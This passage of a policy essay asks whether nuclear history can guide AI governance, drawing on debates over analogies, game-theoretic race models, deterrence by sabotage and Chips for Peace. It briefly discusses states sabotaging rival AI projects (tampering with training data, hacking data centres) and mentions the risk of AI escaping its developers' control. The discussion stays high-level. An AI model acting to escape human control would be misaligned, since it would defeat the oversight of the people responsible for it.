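The three episodes fit the pattern that Hatz reports from Ding's study, in which more complex techniques require more trust:

| Episode | What the experts had to convey | Trust between experts | Result |
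|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | Low | Shared |
| Russia, from 1994 | Detailed methods for protecting weapons and material | Higher, and growing through joint work | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Locks built into modern warheads | Lower | Locks withheld; wider exchange ended in 1999 |

Trust was low in both the Soviet and Chinese episodes, but only the Soviet episode, which involved a simpler technique, led to a successful transfer. The techniques in the Russian episode were complex, as in the Chinese one, but the experts trusted each other more and shared more.

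One can state the mechanism as follows. A state that fears an accident on its rival's side will share a safety technique if its experts can convey it without exposing secrets that the rival could exploit. For a simple technique a description is enough. For a complex one, engineers from both sides have to work through the details together, and governments permit this only when they trust the people and the arrangements involved. The supporting conditions are:

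- The state that has the technique expects to suffer if its rival has an accident.
- Its experts can separate the technique from the secrets that they want to protect.
- If the technique is complex, experts on both sides already have a working relationship.
- The receiving side believes that the offer is genuine, and that accepting it will not expose its own weapons to spying or sabotage.

Three episodes cannot establish all this. Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer an open enemy, and Washington feared that thieves would steal Russian nuclear material. The Soviet and Russian arsenals were also far larger than China's, so the United States had more to gain from making them safe. Either difference might explain part of the result. Inferring trust from the fact that two countries shared something would also be circular. To test Ding's explanation, a researcher has to measure trust separately,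 for example by how long the scientists had worked together.

If the explanation is right, we should expect rivals to find it easiest to share AI safety techniques that a document can convey, such as a description of a dangerous failure or a format for reporting accidents. We should expect engineers to share a method only with groups they have an established relationship with if they can't explain it without revealing how they trained a model. Ding also considers proposals for "permissive action links for AI". Whether developers could share these locks would depend mainly on whether they could explain a lock without explaining the system it locks.

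RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws similar advice from the history of the locks. It warns that American help with safety might also advance Chinese AI capabilities, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management or incident reporting. It also recommends early contact, because past engagement between experts can make later cooperation possible.

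Current relations between U.S. and Chinese nuclear experts suggest how hard that third condition is to meet. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took part in the exchanges with China. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) dates the start of scientific cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s, with nuclear cooperation following soon after. The weapons exchange collapsed in 1999 despite more than twenty-five years of scientific contact. The two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026.

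Someone who looked only at outcomes would count two successes in three attempts, and Laplace's rule would give the next attempt a 60 per cent chance of success. The figure would be the same whether the next attempt was to share a one-page incident report or the training code of a leading model. Ding's explanation gives no percentage, but it gives a reason to expect different results in the two cases, and a government that wants the harder kind of sharing can use it to decide where to begin.

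### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The same dispute over method arose in 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had taken an outside view of the arrival of thinking machines, grouping it with what he saw as earlier transitions to faster growth: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Based on that record, he thought it unlikely that one small group with an AI would take over the world.

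Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, objected to this way of reasoning. Two things that share one property need not share another. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because it resembles an abacus. It would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. Yudkowsky accepted that resemblance is a fair guide when the cases come from the same underlying process, such as Christmas shopping from one year to the next. He thought it unreliable when the cases differ more, especially if people have a motive for choosing one reference class over another.

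In his main example, Yudkowsky mocked people who expected a neural network to think because it was built like a brain, and called this "science by voodoo doll". Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and a later commenter on the post observes that the passage "has aged poorly". Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance did not explain how a network would produce intelligence, but he also expected such networks to fail, which the missing explanation gave him no reason to do. Critics of the nuclear comparison can make the same mistake. If nobody can state the mechanism behind an analogy, the analogy offers little support for its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

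Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, rejected the choice between surface and deep features, arguing that the details a comparison can leave out depend on its purpose. A hammer's length and the weight of its head matter for working out how hard it hits. If the purpose is to decide whether it would look good on a wall, its colour and texture are as "deep" as anything else about it. Hanson argued that economists had found the useful abstractions for studying growth, and that these made the earlier transitions relevant to AI.

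Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) by asking where such categories come from. One can predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other people have died of it. Someone who has never seen a victim can still predict it from what the poison does to the connection between nerve and muscle. Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had already used weak causal reasoning when he put farming and thinking machines in the same category. Hanson answered that researchers had tested his abstractions over decades.

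By this stage, Yudkowsky and Hanson both accepted that the strength of a comparison depends on the reason for choosing its category. In a later discussion under Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson agreed that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum and said the key issue was how well grounded the abstractions are. In the post, Yudkowsky complains of "reference class tennis", in which one person groups AI with changes in economic growth, another groups it with failed prophecies of a new world, and neither can get the other to accept the category.

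Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that statistics from many similar cases are better than imprecise causal models, though he ranked them below precise ones, like those of aerospace engineers. Nobody understands the behaviour of governments as well as chemists understand hemlock, so by his ranking most mechanisms drawn from the Cold War belong at the bottom. But the statistics are poor too, because there are so few cases. Someone who reasons from nuclear history to AI therefore has to work with an imprecise causal model, a tiny sample, or both.

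### The extrapolator's circle

The last step of Cartwright and Hardie's procedure, showing that a nuclear mechanism also operates in AI, requires examining AI. The most serious objection to transferring mechanisms is that someone who knew enough about AI to be sure the mechanism operated there would not need nuclear history. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

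Biologists face the circle whenever they test a chemical on animals to learn what it does to people. According to *Models and mechanisms*, they have to show that the animal is a suitable model when they have only limited information about how people react to it. If they already knew how people reacted to the chemical, they wouldn't need to test it on animals.

Steel's answer is a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage. They then compare the animal with people only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that affects the result.

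One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so toxicologists needed to know which animal people resemble. The liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive compound, enzymes neutralise some of it, and the rest damages the cells' DNA. Mice neutralise far more of the compound than rats. Researchers could therefore concentrate on that stage, without causing cancer in people or comparing every part of human and rodent biology, and they found that people are more like rats.

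Steel adds that researchers can sometimes check one late stage and skip the earlier ones, because an early difference affects the result only if it also changes the later stages. This shortcut works only if the cause has no other route to the effect.

A researcher can try both shortcuts on Ding's mechanism. There is little reason to think that governments fear a rival's AI accidents very differently from its nuclear ones, at least if the accident could spread across borders. Two other stages seem less likely to carry over to AI. A lock on a warhead makes the weapon safer without making the explosion larger, whereas a technique that makes an AI system more reliable may also make it more useful, which is the danger RAND points out. And the experts with the knowledge often work for companies, so a government may not be able to decide alone what they share. A researcher with limited time should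 study those two stages first. If engineers in one country already use safety techniques that a rival's engineers have published, this is evidence from a late stage that the simple kind of sharing works.

Steel's reply shows that extrapolation can work with partial knowledge of the target, but someone still has to judge which stages are likely to differ. Toxicologists can base that judgement on a great deal of research into how mammals resemble one another, while political scientists have no comparable body of knowledge about how states and companies handle dangerous technologies. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, applies Steel's ideas to research on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and argues that many of that field's problems are questions about the limits of extrapolation. The target is also changing, so a stage that researchers checked on last year's systems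 may need checking again.

Policy raises a further problem that aflatoxin did not. Researchers could examine the decisive stage directly in human livers, but an official considering an AI treaty cannot observe how a rival would behave under it, because the treaty does not exist yet. The official can check the early stages now, such as whether inspectors could count chips.

A small trial can bring some of the later stages forward. Before deciding whether to share anything more sensitive, two governments could exchange reports of AI accidents and learn whether the reports were honest and whether anyone acted on them.

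## The case that AI and nuclear technology are too different

Comparing two cases stage by stage is worthwhile only if some of the stages are likely to match. Many critics doubt that they will, although most accept that AI and nuclear technology have features in common. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities, including catastrophic risk, military uses and great-power rivalry, and ten differences, which they judge more important. Counting similarities and differences can't settle the question, so the critics' case depends on the effects of particular differences.

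### Scope, materials and strategic value

Critics most often attack the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a guide, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on its scale. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reply to these proposals in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

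Critics of the comparison first argue that AI has a much wider range of uses. It is a *general-purpose technology*, one that people can use across the whole economy, as they use electricity. Nuclear fission has peaceful uses too, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important use in relations between states is the bomb. A state that renounced advanced AI would give up any benefits to its hospitals, banks and factories as well as the military uses, so it would presumably want much more in return than a state that renounces nuclear weapons.

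AI also lacks a material that a few states can keep from the rest. The plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs require are scarce. Kahn and Horowitz describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear materials to countries that want electricity and refuse them to countries that want bombs. Such a cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the materials elsewhere. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But Kahn and Horowitz think Chinese firms could eventually catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China, and note that better algorithms can improve performance without better chips. A trained model is software, so people can copy it without limit, and companies make money by spreading it.

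Finally, simply having the technology matters more for nuclear weapons than for AI. Even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, so it makes sense to divide states into those that have the bomb and those that don't. The NPT does this by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1967. Kahn and Horowitz think AI is more like the aircraft carrier or the combustion engine, whose value depends on how good it is. It is hard to imagine a date or test that would separate countries that "have" AI from those that don't.

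They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make possession all-or-nothing. In June 2025 they called the idea ambiguous and unproven. If such a system is built, this difference between AI and nuclear technology may disappear, but AI will still be software that people can copy.

The critics disagree about whether AI differs from nuclear technology in its need for physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero call this need a "fortunate similarity", because few actors have the computing power to train an advanced model, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the supply. In their view, control breaks down later, when a developer releases a model openly. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border undetected, but anyone can download an open model and cheaply train away its safeguards.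 Judging how well chip controls work requires evidence about AI itself, not a list of its differences from nuclear technology.

Instead of the IAEA, Kahn and Horowitz recommend modelling AI governance on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their objections to the nuclear comparison also apply to these comparisons. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses. An airliner, unlike an AI model, can't be downloaded. Kahn and Horowitz could answer that they want existing bodies to regulate AI sector by sector, as it enters medicine or aviation, and that AI's generality matters less within a single sector. This is a good answer, but it depends on specifying what the comparison is for, and a defender of the nuclear comparison can do the same.

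### Public release, safety and the Manhattan Project

A *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons quotes adds another difference, which is that the world of nuclear weapons has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that people can use and improve. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within months of its launch in 2022.

Gibbons explains that this matters because a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, within half an hour of a launch, while a released model does harm indirectly, when people use it to develop a biological weapon, for example, or to attack infrastructure. The procedures for ordering a launch guard against one terrible decision and offer little guidance on millions of users who each make their own decisions.

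Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and that analysts have neglected what the analogies imply for safety and for talk of a new Manhattan Project. She wants to give the American government time to address the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme to build such AI first would use up that time. She still finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility.

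The differences between AI and nuclear technology are easiest to misinterpret when the subject is safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) opens with American nuclear researchers of the Cold War, and argues that AI models used in defence must meet the risk thresholds that already apply to safety-critical systems. Engineers know what a reactor is for and can list many of the ways it might fail, which they cannot yet do for a general-purpose model. A critic could cite this difference as an objection, but it does not justify relaxing the thresholds. It may instead justify keeping general-purpose models away from any system to which the thresholds apply.

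AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion, adjusted for inflation. The investors in Stargate, a private venture to build data centres, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. Since investors are already supplying the money for AI, the wartime project does not show that the state must supply it. The article rejects that lesson from nuclear history but draws another, arguing that a race to superintelligence would leave the United States less secure, as the nuclear arms race did. It calls this danger the "Manhattan Trap".

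*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter, the slow cooling that could follow a nuclear war, as a closer comparison.

In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion from October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) ask why AI's leading figures so often compare it to the bomb. They also consider what eight decades of experience with nuclear non-proliferation, non-use and verification can teach about a very different technology. Their main conclusion is that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, which they say is also true of nuclear weapons.

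Two weeks earlier, Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) had drawn lessons for AI from nuclear verification. One is to work out definitions and technical methods now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Negotiators will struggle if they cannot agree on what counts as a missile or an AI model, however different the two technologies are. Panda can therefore take that lesson from nuclear history while doubting much of the wider comparison.

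### Whether to use analogies at all

Some critics object to analogies in general. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Matthew Barnett on how analogies mislead people who mistake them for arguments. Barnett argues that an analogy can give the impression that the speaker has a specific, credible model of AI when the speaker has none. People also pick the analogy that suits their conclusion. Someone who wants AI to seem dangerous compares it to a chimpanzee raised in a family home, without explaining why a golden retriever would be a worse comparison. Barnett wants people to argue from detailed evidence about AI instead.

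Nuclear history makes this kind of selection easy, because an optimist about AI treaties can cite the NPT, a pessimist can cite the failed plan of 1946, and both can sound well informed. Barnett does accept analogies to explain an idea, and as evidence if the speaker has looked for all the relevant cases. That condition is essentially the rule for building a fair reference class.

Governments lack direct evidence about AI on some questions they need to answer, such as how a rival would behave under a future treaty. Extrapolating from current trends does not solve this problem, because it also assumes that the future will resemble a past case, though a more recent one.

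Barnett's advice is therefore much better for some questions than for others. We can learn almost nothing about how a language model will behave from studying uranium. But the parties to an AI treaty would include governments that negotiated nuclear treaties, in some cases through the same ministries. Nuclear history is fairly direct evidence of how the American or Russian government responds to a demand for inspections, even if the technologies have little in common.

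### What each difference damages

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* also sets out the form of an argument by analogy, with cigarettes as the example:

1. *B* → *C*: cigarettes might do more harm than good, and they receive government regulation.
2. *A* ~ *B*: AI is sufficiently similar to cigarettes in the relevant ways.
3. Therefore *A* → *C*: AI should receive government regulation.

Nobody can judge the second line without knowing what *C* is. For example, that AI does not cause lung cancer would be a serious objection if *C* were a ban on using AI indoors, but it is no objection if *C* is that a government should regulate a harmful product.

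The same test helps sort the differences that critics list. Some weaken a forecast based on nuclear history, because they change the chance that AI will turn out as nuclear technology did. Others remove a condition that supports one mechanism but don't affect other mechanisms. The rest only make the two technologies less alike on the surface.

| Difference | What it damages | The inference at stake |
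|---|---|---|
| AI is useful across the whole economy | Forecast of the outcome | Most states able to build the bomb held back, so most will hold back from advanced AI |
| AI's strategic value rises gradually with its quality | Forecast of the outcome | Few states will have powerful AI, as few have the bomb |
| AI needs no material as scarce as enriched uranium | Supporting condition | Suppliers can keep a technology in few hands by withholding an input |
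| Anyone can copy an openly released model | Supporting condition | Governments can detect and stop transfers between countries |
| Private companies lead development | Supporting condition | An agreement between governments binds the people who build the technology |
| AI has not yet caused mass deaths | Supporting condition | A catastrophe makes rivals willing to accept limits |
| AI can resemble human intelligence | Surface likeness | None of the above |

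AI's resemblance to a person, in the bottom row, might matter a great deal to an argument that the public will come to fear AI as it came to fear radiation.

A long list of differences between AI and nuclear technology does the most damage to forecasts of outcomes. Predicting that AI will stay in few hands because the bomb did means assuming that AI resembles the bomb in everything that contributed to that result. Historians still disagree about what contributed, so the forecaster cannot safely dismiss any difference on the list. Someone who argues that a mechanism will carry over to AI has to defend only the conditions that mechanism needs, but a single difference in one of those conditions can defeat the argument. For example, a cartel achieves nothing if it has nothing to withhold, however many other features match.

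AI models are easy to copy, which makes the export cartel almost unworkable once a developer has released a model. This difference matters much less to Tallarita's argument in *Why would anyone build it?* (2026). Tallarita asks why scientists kept working on an atomic bomb that they knew could wipe out humanity, and finds answers that sound "eerily similar" to what AI developers say today. The argument is about the builders' motives, which could be the same whether or not others can copy the result. A stronger objection is that many of the physicists feared a German bomb during a war against Germany, whereas AI developers are not at war with their competitors.

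Tallarita goes further and concludes that people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is feasible. That is a forecast, so it is open to many more objections. Even if the motives matched perfectly, governments might stop the work or investors might refuse to pay for it.

Whether private development counts as a difference between AI and nuclear technology depends on which part of nuclear history is used for comparison. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. This is a serious difference for anyone who reasons from arms control treaties, because governments owned the missiles. But private companies own most American nuclear reactors, so a lawyer who wants to adapt the liability rules for reactor accidents to AI can count private development as a similarity that supports the comparison.

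### The line between peaceful and dangerous uses

Some of the claimed differences also oversimplify nuclear history. Klyman and Piliero, for example, write that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use". A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States seeks energy agreements in which its partners promise not to enrich uranium. They argue that AI has no such line because a system that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

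The historian Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, answers this kind of argument in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay for a research centre at RWTH Aachen University. She points out that most proliferation crises centred on disagreement about where the line was. States settled this through long political, legal and technical negotiation. They adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

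India's 1974 nuclear test shows how blurred the line between peaceful and military uses once was. India made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful too. That claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the NPT, which India had not signed, promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. After the test, the main supplier countries began to agree on stricter export rules. The clear nuclear line that critics contrast with the blurred one in AI is the result of decades of bargaining, and bargaining over AI has barely begun.

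Röhrlich's reply removes only part of the difference. Nuclear negotiators had something physical to bargain over. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent in the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Governments could argue for years over how much enrichment to allow and still agree on how to measure it. Klyman and Piliero can therefore still make a narrower claim, that nobody yet has an equally good measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

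Röhrlich also doubts the familiar story that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent its spread, and the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to create. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Röhrlich argues that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks, and to shape the new world order.

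If so, the absence of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima is a weaker objection than it looks. Part of the IAEA's appeal came from what its members stood to gain, and governments could offer each other benefits from AI without waiting for a disaster. The bombings may still have been necessary, since Eisenhower made the offer after them, but they were clearly not enough to produce a quick agreement.

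### Concepts, warnings and options

Hatz accepts most of the differences but thinks critics overlook how researchers use the comparison. In the 43 works she reviewed, researchers use nuclear history to supply concepts for analysing rivalry, to warn against approaches that will not work, and to widen the range of policies that people take seriously. She argues that none of these uses requires as close a similarity as copying a nuclear policy would.

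This is most convincing for concepts. The scholars she reviews tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon. Stafford and colleagues therefore combined the security dilemma with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of being first. In their model, spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model can be useful even if nothing from the Cold War happens again, because its assumptions are about AI and readers can check them against how AI is developed.

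A borrowed concept can still imply a prediction. The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" recalls a nuclear stand-off that held, but the threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rivals can discover its AI project and reach it in time. Someone can use the phrase to describe a possible strategy without assuming that these conditions hold, but anyone who expects the strategy to keep the peace has to assume that they do.

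Warnings fit Hatz's claim less well. She reports one from Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The warning applies only if the same cause could operate again. One country would need to have a lead in AI that the agreement preserved, and the countries trailing it would have to care more about that lead than about the dangers of an unrestricted race. A critic who thinks AI is too different from the bomb for the NPT to be a model cannot then cite the failure of 1946 as proof that an AI plan would fail, because both inferences depend on a cause from nuclear history also operating in AI.

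Warnings drawn from nuclear history require less similarity between AI and nuclear technology than recommendations do, because a treaty usually has to meet many conditions to succeed but can fail if it misses just one. An official who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that rivals would see a proposal as a trap has good reason to redraft it, but would want much better odds of success before founding an agency on the IAEA's model.

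Hatz also has in mind warnings that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. For instance, inspectors who can account for uranium may be unable to track software. Hatz is right that this kind of lesson comes from the differences between the two technologies and doesn't require the same cause to recur with AI. A researcher can use the nuclear case to decide what to check, then answer the question from knowledge of AI. But the researcher must still understand why the policy worked for nuclear technology. If the IAEA succeeded mainly because states valued the technology it offered, the difficulty of tracking software is not the main concern.

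Using nuclear history only to suggest policy options requires less similarity between the two technologies than any other use of it. Hatz notes that Niels Bohr could seriously propose international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for AI. An idea may get a hearing today because respectable people once proposed it, but the differences critics point to are still relevant to whether it would work.

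*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a current American proposal, would have government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, based partly on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. Such a scheme can be proposed without showing that an AI model resembles a reactor, but to carry it out, the agencies would need something to measure. The Energy Department can sort its facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. There is no equivalent measure for an AI model that might help with a cyberattack or escape human control. The framework would give the agencies six months to publish a scale and would have them test it against real AI incidents.

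## Nuclear history explained by the actions of states

Most writers who apply nuclear history to AI governance treat states as the actors. When they write that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946, for example, they describe thousands of officials as one actor with one purpose. This is a simplification, but political scientists have a well-developed theory of why it works.

### Waltz's theory

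Kenneth Waltz presented the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Within a country, someone under attack can call the police, but states have no such authority to call on. Waltz called this *anarchy*, meaning the absence of a ruler, not disorder. A state cannot count on anyone to rescue it if it neglects its defences, so it has to watch what its rivals could do and keep up with them.

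Waltz compared states to companies in a market. Companies have different owners and ideals, but those that keep losing money close, and the survivors copy whatever succeeds. An economist can therefore explain a good deal about prices without studying individual managers. Waltz argued that rival states similarly come to behave alike because those that ignore competitive pressure suffer for it. His argument does not require their leaders to be clever or aggressive.

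The Cold War fits this explanation well. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite political systems, but both built bombers, then land-based missiles, then missile submarines. Both also tried to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robichaud describes a "tacit partnership" between them, with serious negotiations from 1965. By then Kennedy was dead and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader during the Cuban missile crisis, had lost power. The shared interest outlasted both men, as we would expect if it came from their countries' positions.

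Waltz claimed to explain pressures and recurring patterns, not what a particular government would do on a given day. His theory therefore offers mechanisms more than outcomes. Two of these mechanisms matter most for AI.

One is deterrence. A state that nobody will protect can protect itself by threatening an attacker with more harm than the attack is worth. A modest nuclear force is enough for this, provided that enough of it would survive a first strike to hit back. In 1981 Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make war less likely. Scott Sagan disputed this by studying the military organisations that handle the weapons.

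The other is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. It follows from anarchy because no one can guarantee that a rival's weapons are only for defence. Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones. For example, missile defences that protect a country's cities from attack could also protect them from retaliation after that country has struck first, so a rival has reason to fear them.

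### Two states deciding whether to race

A small example shows how fear alone can cause a race. Two states must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race for a powerful technology or hold back. Each cell lists invented payoffs for how good the result is for each state, with State A's first.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
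| **State A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. But a state that restrains while the other races gets nothing, so its choice depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains. Then:

- restraint pays 4*p* on average;
- racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2.

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back will race, even though it would prefer that neither did. If the other state reasons the same way, both race and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

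Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser. The average payoff from racing is then 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so a state will race even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint.

Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders in a stag hunt need reassurance, but in a prisoner's dilemma reassurance does not help and they have to change the payoffs. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about which game the United States and China are playing.

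States find it hard to reassure each other even in the stag hunt. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate carries little information in such games. A state that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if the other restrains, so a state has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do.

### Verification, vulnerability and fair terms

This is why arms control negotiators care so much about verification. Take the harder game, in which racing alone pays 5, and add inspectors. Let *d* be the chance that they discover a secret programme early enough for the other state to catch up, which leaves both with 2. Cheating on a state that restrains now pays 5 − 3*d* on average. The state that kept its word gets 2*d* instead of 0 when the other cheats. Working through the same comparison as before, restraint is worthwhile when

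*p* ≥ 2(1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*)

If *d* is 1/2, the threshold is 2/3, the same as in the stag hunt. So inspectors who catch only half of all cheating in time can make an agreement possible where no promise would have. If *d* is below 1/3, the threshold is above 1, so no amount of trust is enough.

Mutual vulnerability also changes the payoffs, because a state gains much less from getting ahead if its rival can still destroy it. If that lowers the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3, the game is a stag hunt again, even without inspectors.

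Fair terms matter for a different reason. Suppose an agreement would freeze one state's lead, so that mutual restraint is worth only 1 to the state behind. That state does better by racing whatever the leader does, because it gets 3 instead of 1 if the leader holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the leader races. Better inspection cannot help if the state objects to the deal itself. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, explain the Soviet rejection of the 1946 plan this way.

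According to Hatz, they explain the success of the NPT by arguing that it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and found that both would gain from limiting the further spread of the bomb. The treaty did not require either superpower to give up a lead. Both kept their arsenals, and the states that renounced the bomb were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology.

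The timing supports this account but does not show that vulnerability was decisive. China's first test in 1964 and the prospect of a West German bomb also gave Washington and Moscow reasons to act, and they might have done so even without large arsenals pointed at each other. Boudreaux and colleagues nevertheless draw the lesson that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and what they would gain from restraint.

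### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the vulnerability already exists. Like Waltz, they begin with an international system that has no central authority, in which states look to their own strength. They then reason as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Its rivals are threatened in both cases.
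2. Those rivals can disable an AI project fairly easily. They could bribe insiders to tamper with the training data, hack the cooling systems of a data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it.
3. A state that bids for dominance must therefore expect sabotage before it succeeds, so it has little reason to try.

This is the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" that Hatz describes. In the two-state game, sabotage can discourage racing, as inspection can. If a rival has more than a one-in-three chance of disabling the project and forcing both sides back to a payoff of 2, the expected payoff from racing alone is lower than the 4 from mutual restraint.

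Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this stand-off to stay stable on its own. They note that missile defences threatened nuclear deterrence and that the superpowers limited them by treaty in 1972. The equivalent in AI would be an understanding not to build fortified data centres. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction, and a rival could attack during that time. They also want governments to place large data centres far from cities, to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and to allow inspections, because without them a rival might attack a data centre that only runs consumer services.

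The proposal transfers the mechanism of deterrence but changes the threat. Instead of retaliating after an attack, as a nuclear power threatens to do, a state has to strike first, in peacetime, based on an estimate of what its rival's AI project might become. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a precedent that makes this look difficult. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when it was vastly stronger than China, but it did not attack, and China got the bomb. Chinese leaders might therefore doubt that the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre now that China has hundreds of nuclear weapons.

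Covert sabotage is more credible. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues also cite, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. It delayed Iran's programme but did not end it. A delay is useful if the state behind the sabotage uses the time to catch up or negotiate.

James Fearon, another political scientist who reasons from the positions of states, doubts the first step of the argument. In his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers for RAND and Perry World House, he argues that advanced AI will neither let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons nor give it a perfect defence against them. The rival could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks, and an attacker could never practise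 the actual attack beforehand. In Fearon's view, even a state with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power.

If Fearon is right, a state gains less by racing alone than *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes, so rivals have less reason to race or to risk a war by sabotaging each other. The old nuclear deterrence would prevent much of what the new kind is meant to prevent. However, Fearon's argument covers only domination by force, not the other danger in the first step, an AI that escapes its developers' control.

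### Chips for Peace

Deterrence relies on threats. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, puts more weight on what states could gain from an agreement. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which Eisenhower proposed the IAEA. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that make three commitments:

- They regulate their own frontier AI companies to prevent catastrophes.
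- They share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries.
- They deny advanced chips and cloud computing to states that stay outside.

In the two-state game, sharing benefits raises the payoff from restraint, and export controls lower the payoff from racing. O'Keefe thinks the group could enforce this because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Inspectors from a central body would check compliance, members would review each other, and powerful members would use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules could lose access to the chips.

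O'Keefe notes that if members share chips or trained models too freely, a state could take them and leave. It might be safer to keep a model on the group's own computers and offer members access to it, because the group can withdraw that access.

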